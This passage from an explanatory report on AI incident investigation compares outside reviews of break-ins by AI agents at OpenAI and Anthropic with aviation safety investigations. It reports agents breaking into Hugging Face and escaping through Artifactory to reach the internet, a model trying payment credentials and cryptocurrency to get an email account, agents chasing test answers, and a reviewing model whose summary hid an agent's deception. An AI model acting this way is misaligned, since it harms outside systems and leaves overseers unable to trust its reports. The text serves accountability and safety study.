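OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of intrusion. After the researchers pointed out its limitations, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then substantially revised their findings.

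Wijk and colleagues could not read all of this themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

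Still, the outside researchers disagreed with OpenAI, which had described agents trying to steal solutions to the test. According to the researchers, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. But the agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. If this is right, guarding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

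The researchers admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation has a reason to be tactful, and readers can't tell what the investigator left out for that reason.

METR's later agreement with Anthropic, announced in September, gives METR broader access. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the four break-ins, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

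METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation by early December 2026. Its 5 November report on Anthropic was about how AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks independent researchers should lead or closely review a proper investigation, and be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, METR's staff could not run the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside their scope.

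### Questions from Congress

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress sent Anthropic 17 questions about the three break-ins it had then disclosed, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). They also asked it to release the logs. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. The unanswered ones included:

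- how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits, and whether Anthropic had told anyone affected;
- what period, models and kinds of test the search of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones;
- whether anyone had warned the company of the risk;
- what instructions the models had received and what their reasoning showed;
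- how one model had tried to obtain money, and how close it had come;
- when staff must report an incident to leadership, affected parties and the government;
- what Anthropic still did not know about each incident.

Casar also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had noticed unusual network traffic before the search began. OpenAI's report had just shown that the answer to such a question can be very informative.

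Anthropic addressed some of this in its September assessment, which disclosed the fourth incident. The company also released the full Mythos 5 transcript. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use credentials for payment services and to find cryptocurrency. It then found a free email service instead.

The first question is the most relevant to near-miss reporting, because the answer would be a count of events that were mostly too minor to make the news. But Casar can't compel an answer, because letters from individual members of Congress have no legal force. A congressional committee could issue a subpoena.

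### A public investigator

Congress has charged the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with establishing the facts and probable cause of civil aviation accidents and serious incidents, so the Board doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate. It can also subpoena evidence. An airline therefore can't limit the Board to seven questions or remove passages from its report. The Board can't order changes, but it publishes its recommendations and tracks what happens to them.

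AI has no equivalent. According to ExecutiveGov, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a five-member board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. GovAI wants governments to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, and to specify what data developers must preserve. It notes that EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

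A public board would investigate more slowly than a company. The NTSB took a year to finish its investigation of the collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, and a developer may replace a model several times in a year. But the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations 41 days after the collision, and an AI board could also make urgent recommendations before finishing an investigation.

### The warnings before the Reagan National collision

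On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB soon found that there had been 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aeroplanes from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial flight operations at Reagan National Airport (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these events, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

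The Board's final analysis covered a longer period but only helicopters on two routes. It found 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025, as the Board's chairwoman told a congressional committee in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Missing outcomes were not the obstacle here, because every earlier encounter was known to have ended without a collision.

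The FAA had the data on the 15,214 events. According to FlightGlobal, Homendy told reporters that it came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the agency "could have used any time". Other warnings were scattered, and NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists five civil reporting programmes, the Army's own reports and three sources of data on aircraft positions.

The Board made 74 findings, several of which help explain why nobody acted. FAA rules required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but the agency could produce no record of any for the Washington area. On the route involved, a helicopter flying at the recommended maximum of 200 feet along the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane landing on runway 33. A reviewer could have worked this out from charts, without any near-miss reports.

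NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA did not act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators. The Army took little part in safety reporting and had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports. As a result, Army safety staff did not recognise that helicopters routinely flew above the permitted altitude.

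Many of the encounters also looked normal. According to CBS News, an FAA official told investigators that most of the operations his agency had examined complied with the rules. Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chair, told the broadcaster that the close encounters had come to look like "noise in the data". AI developers could also overlook near-misses if they only look for broken rules, since the instructions behind the Philadelphia tip did not forbid ordinary forms.

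The Board's statement of probable cause, quoted in FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, includes the failure to review the data and act on recommendations. If the Board had blamed only the helicopter's altitude or the controller's workload, the FAA could have kept collecting reports and doing little with them.

Three days after the Board's urgent recommendations, the FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts. The Board classified this response as better than it had asked for, but kept its request for an alternative route open while the FAA worked on one. The FAA later published a safety review of helicopter routes at other airports, but it left out Reagan National. The agency told the Board in January 2026 that it had analysed that airspace too, but it had not handed over the analysis by the time of the final report. Homendy could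 point to these gaps because the Board follows up on its recommendations.

### What news reports can teach

Without a public investigator, outsiders often turn to collections of news stories. Richards, Benn and Zilka examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). They agree with critics that news reports generally lack the technical detail developers need to avoid repeating a mistake. A journalist may learn that a chatbot gave dangerous advice but not which version was running or whether a filter had failed.

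The database's editors have tried to fill this gap by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 48 of the 962 incidents had one. The first pedestrian death caused by an automated vehicle was better documented, because the crash was a transport accident and official investigators published their findings. This allowed one researcher to identify 24 sources of risk from public reports, including organisational ones.

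News reports are also a poor basis for estimating rates, because they leave out most near-misses. The number of news reports per incident ranges from one to 58, which reflects media attention more than severity.

The database is better for finding recurring kinds of harm and seeing how companies react. Richards and colleagues found that being able to identify the company behind an incident did not reliably lead to more accountability. They also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial responses than individual users did. Developers can use the database to find hazards they haven't considered, but they shouldn't conclude that a hazard is rare just because it appears in few stories.

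### Judging a programme from outside

An outsider can't inspect every case but can ask for a few figures, all of which a company could present misleadingly.

| Measure | What to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes | The share of events whose outcome a recipient or other evidence confirmed | The developer may have followed up only the easy cases |
| Time to notify | Days from the event and days from its discovery, given separately | An average leaves out recipients whom nobody has told |
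| Fixes tested | The share of fixes that somebody tried to get round, and how many times | The test may cover only the route used before |
| Repeat events | Later events with the same cause or the same result | Narrow definitions hide repeats |
| Number of reports | Reports per run, divided by severity | A fall may mean that people have stopped reporting |

OpenAI's experience in July shows how the count of repeats depends on the definition. OpenAI said the second escape through Artifactory used a separate, previously unknown vulnerability, so a count based on software flaws would show no repeat. But agents had again used the same system to reach the internet, which makes it a repeat for anyone they might attack.

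Outsiders should also ask how often alerts lead staff to stop a run, as well as how fast the alerts arrive. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate is encouraging, but staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

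A fall in near-miss reports is easy to misread because it can mean either fewer near-misses or less reporting. Suppose a developer's reports drop from 1,000 a year to 600 while usage stays the same, with serious reports steady at 50 and minor ones down from 950 to 550. The company may have fixed a common minor fault, but staff may also have stopped reporting small events, or managers may have started to treat reports as a sign of failure. The company could check by planting test incidents. If staff and monitors report as many of those as they did the year before, near-misses have probably become less common.
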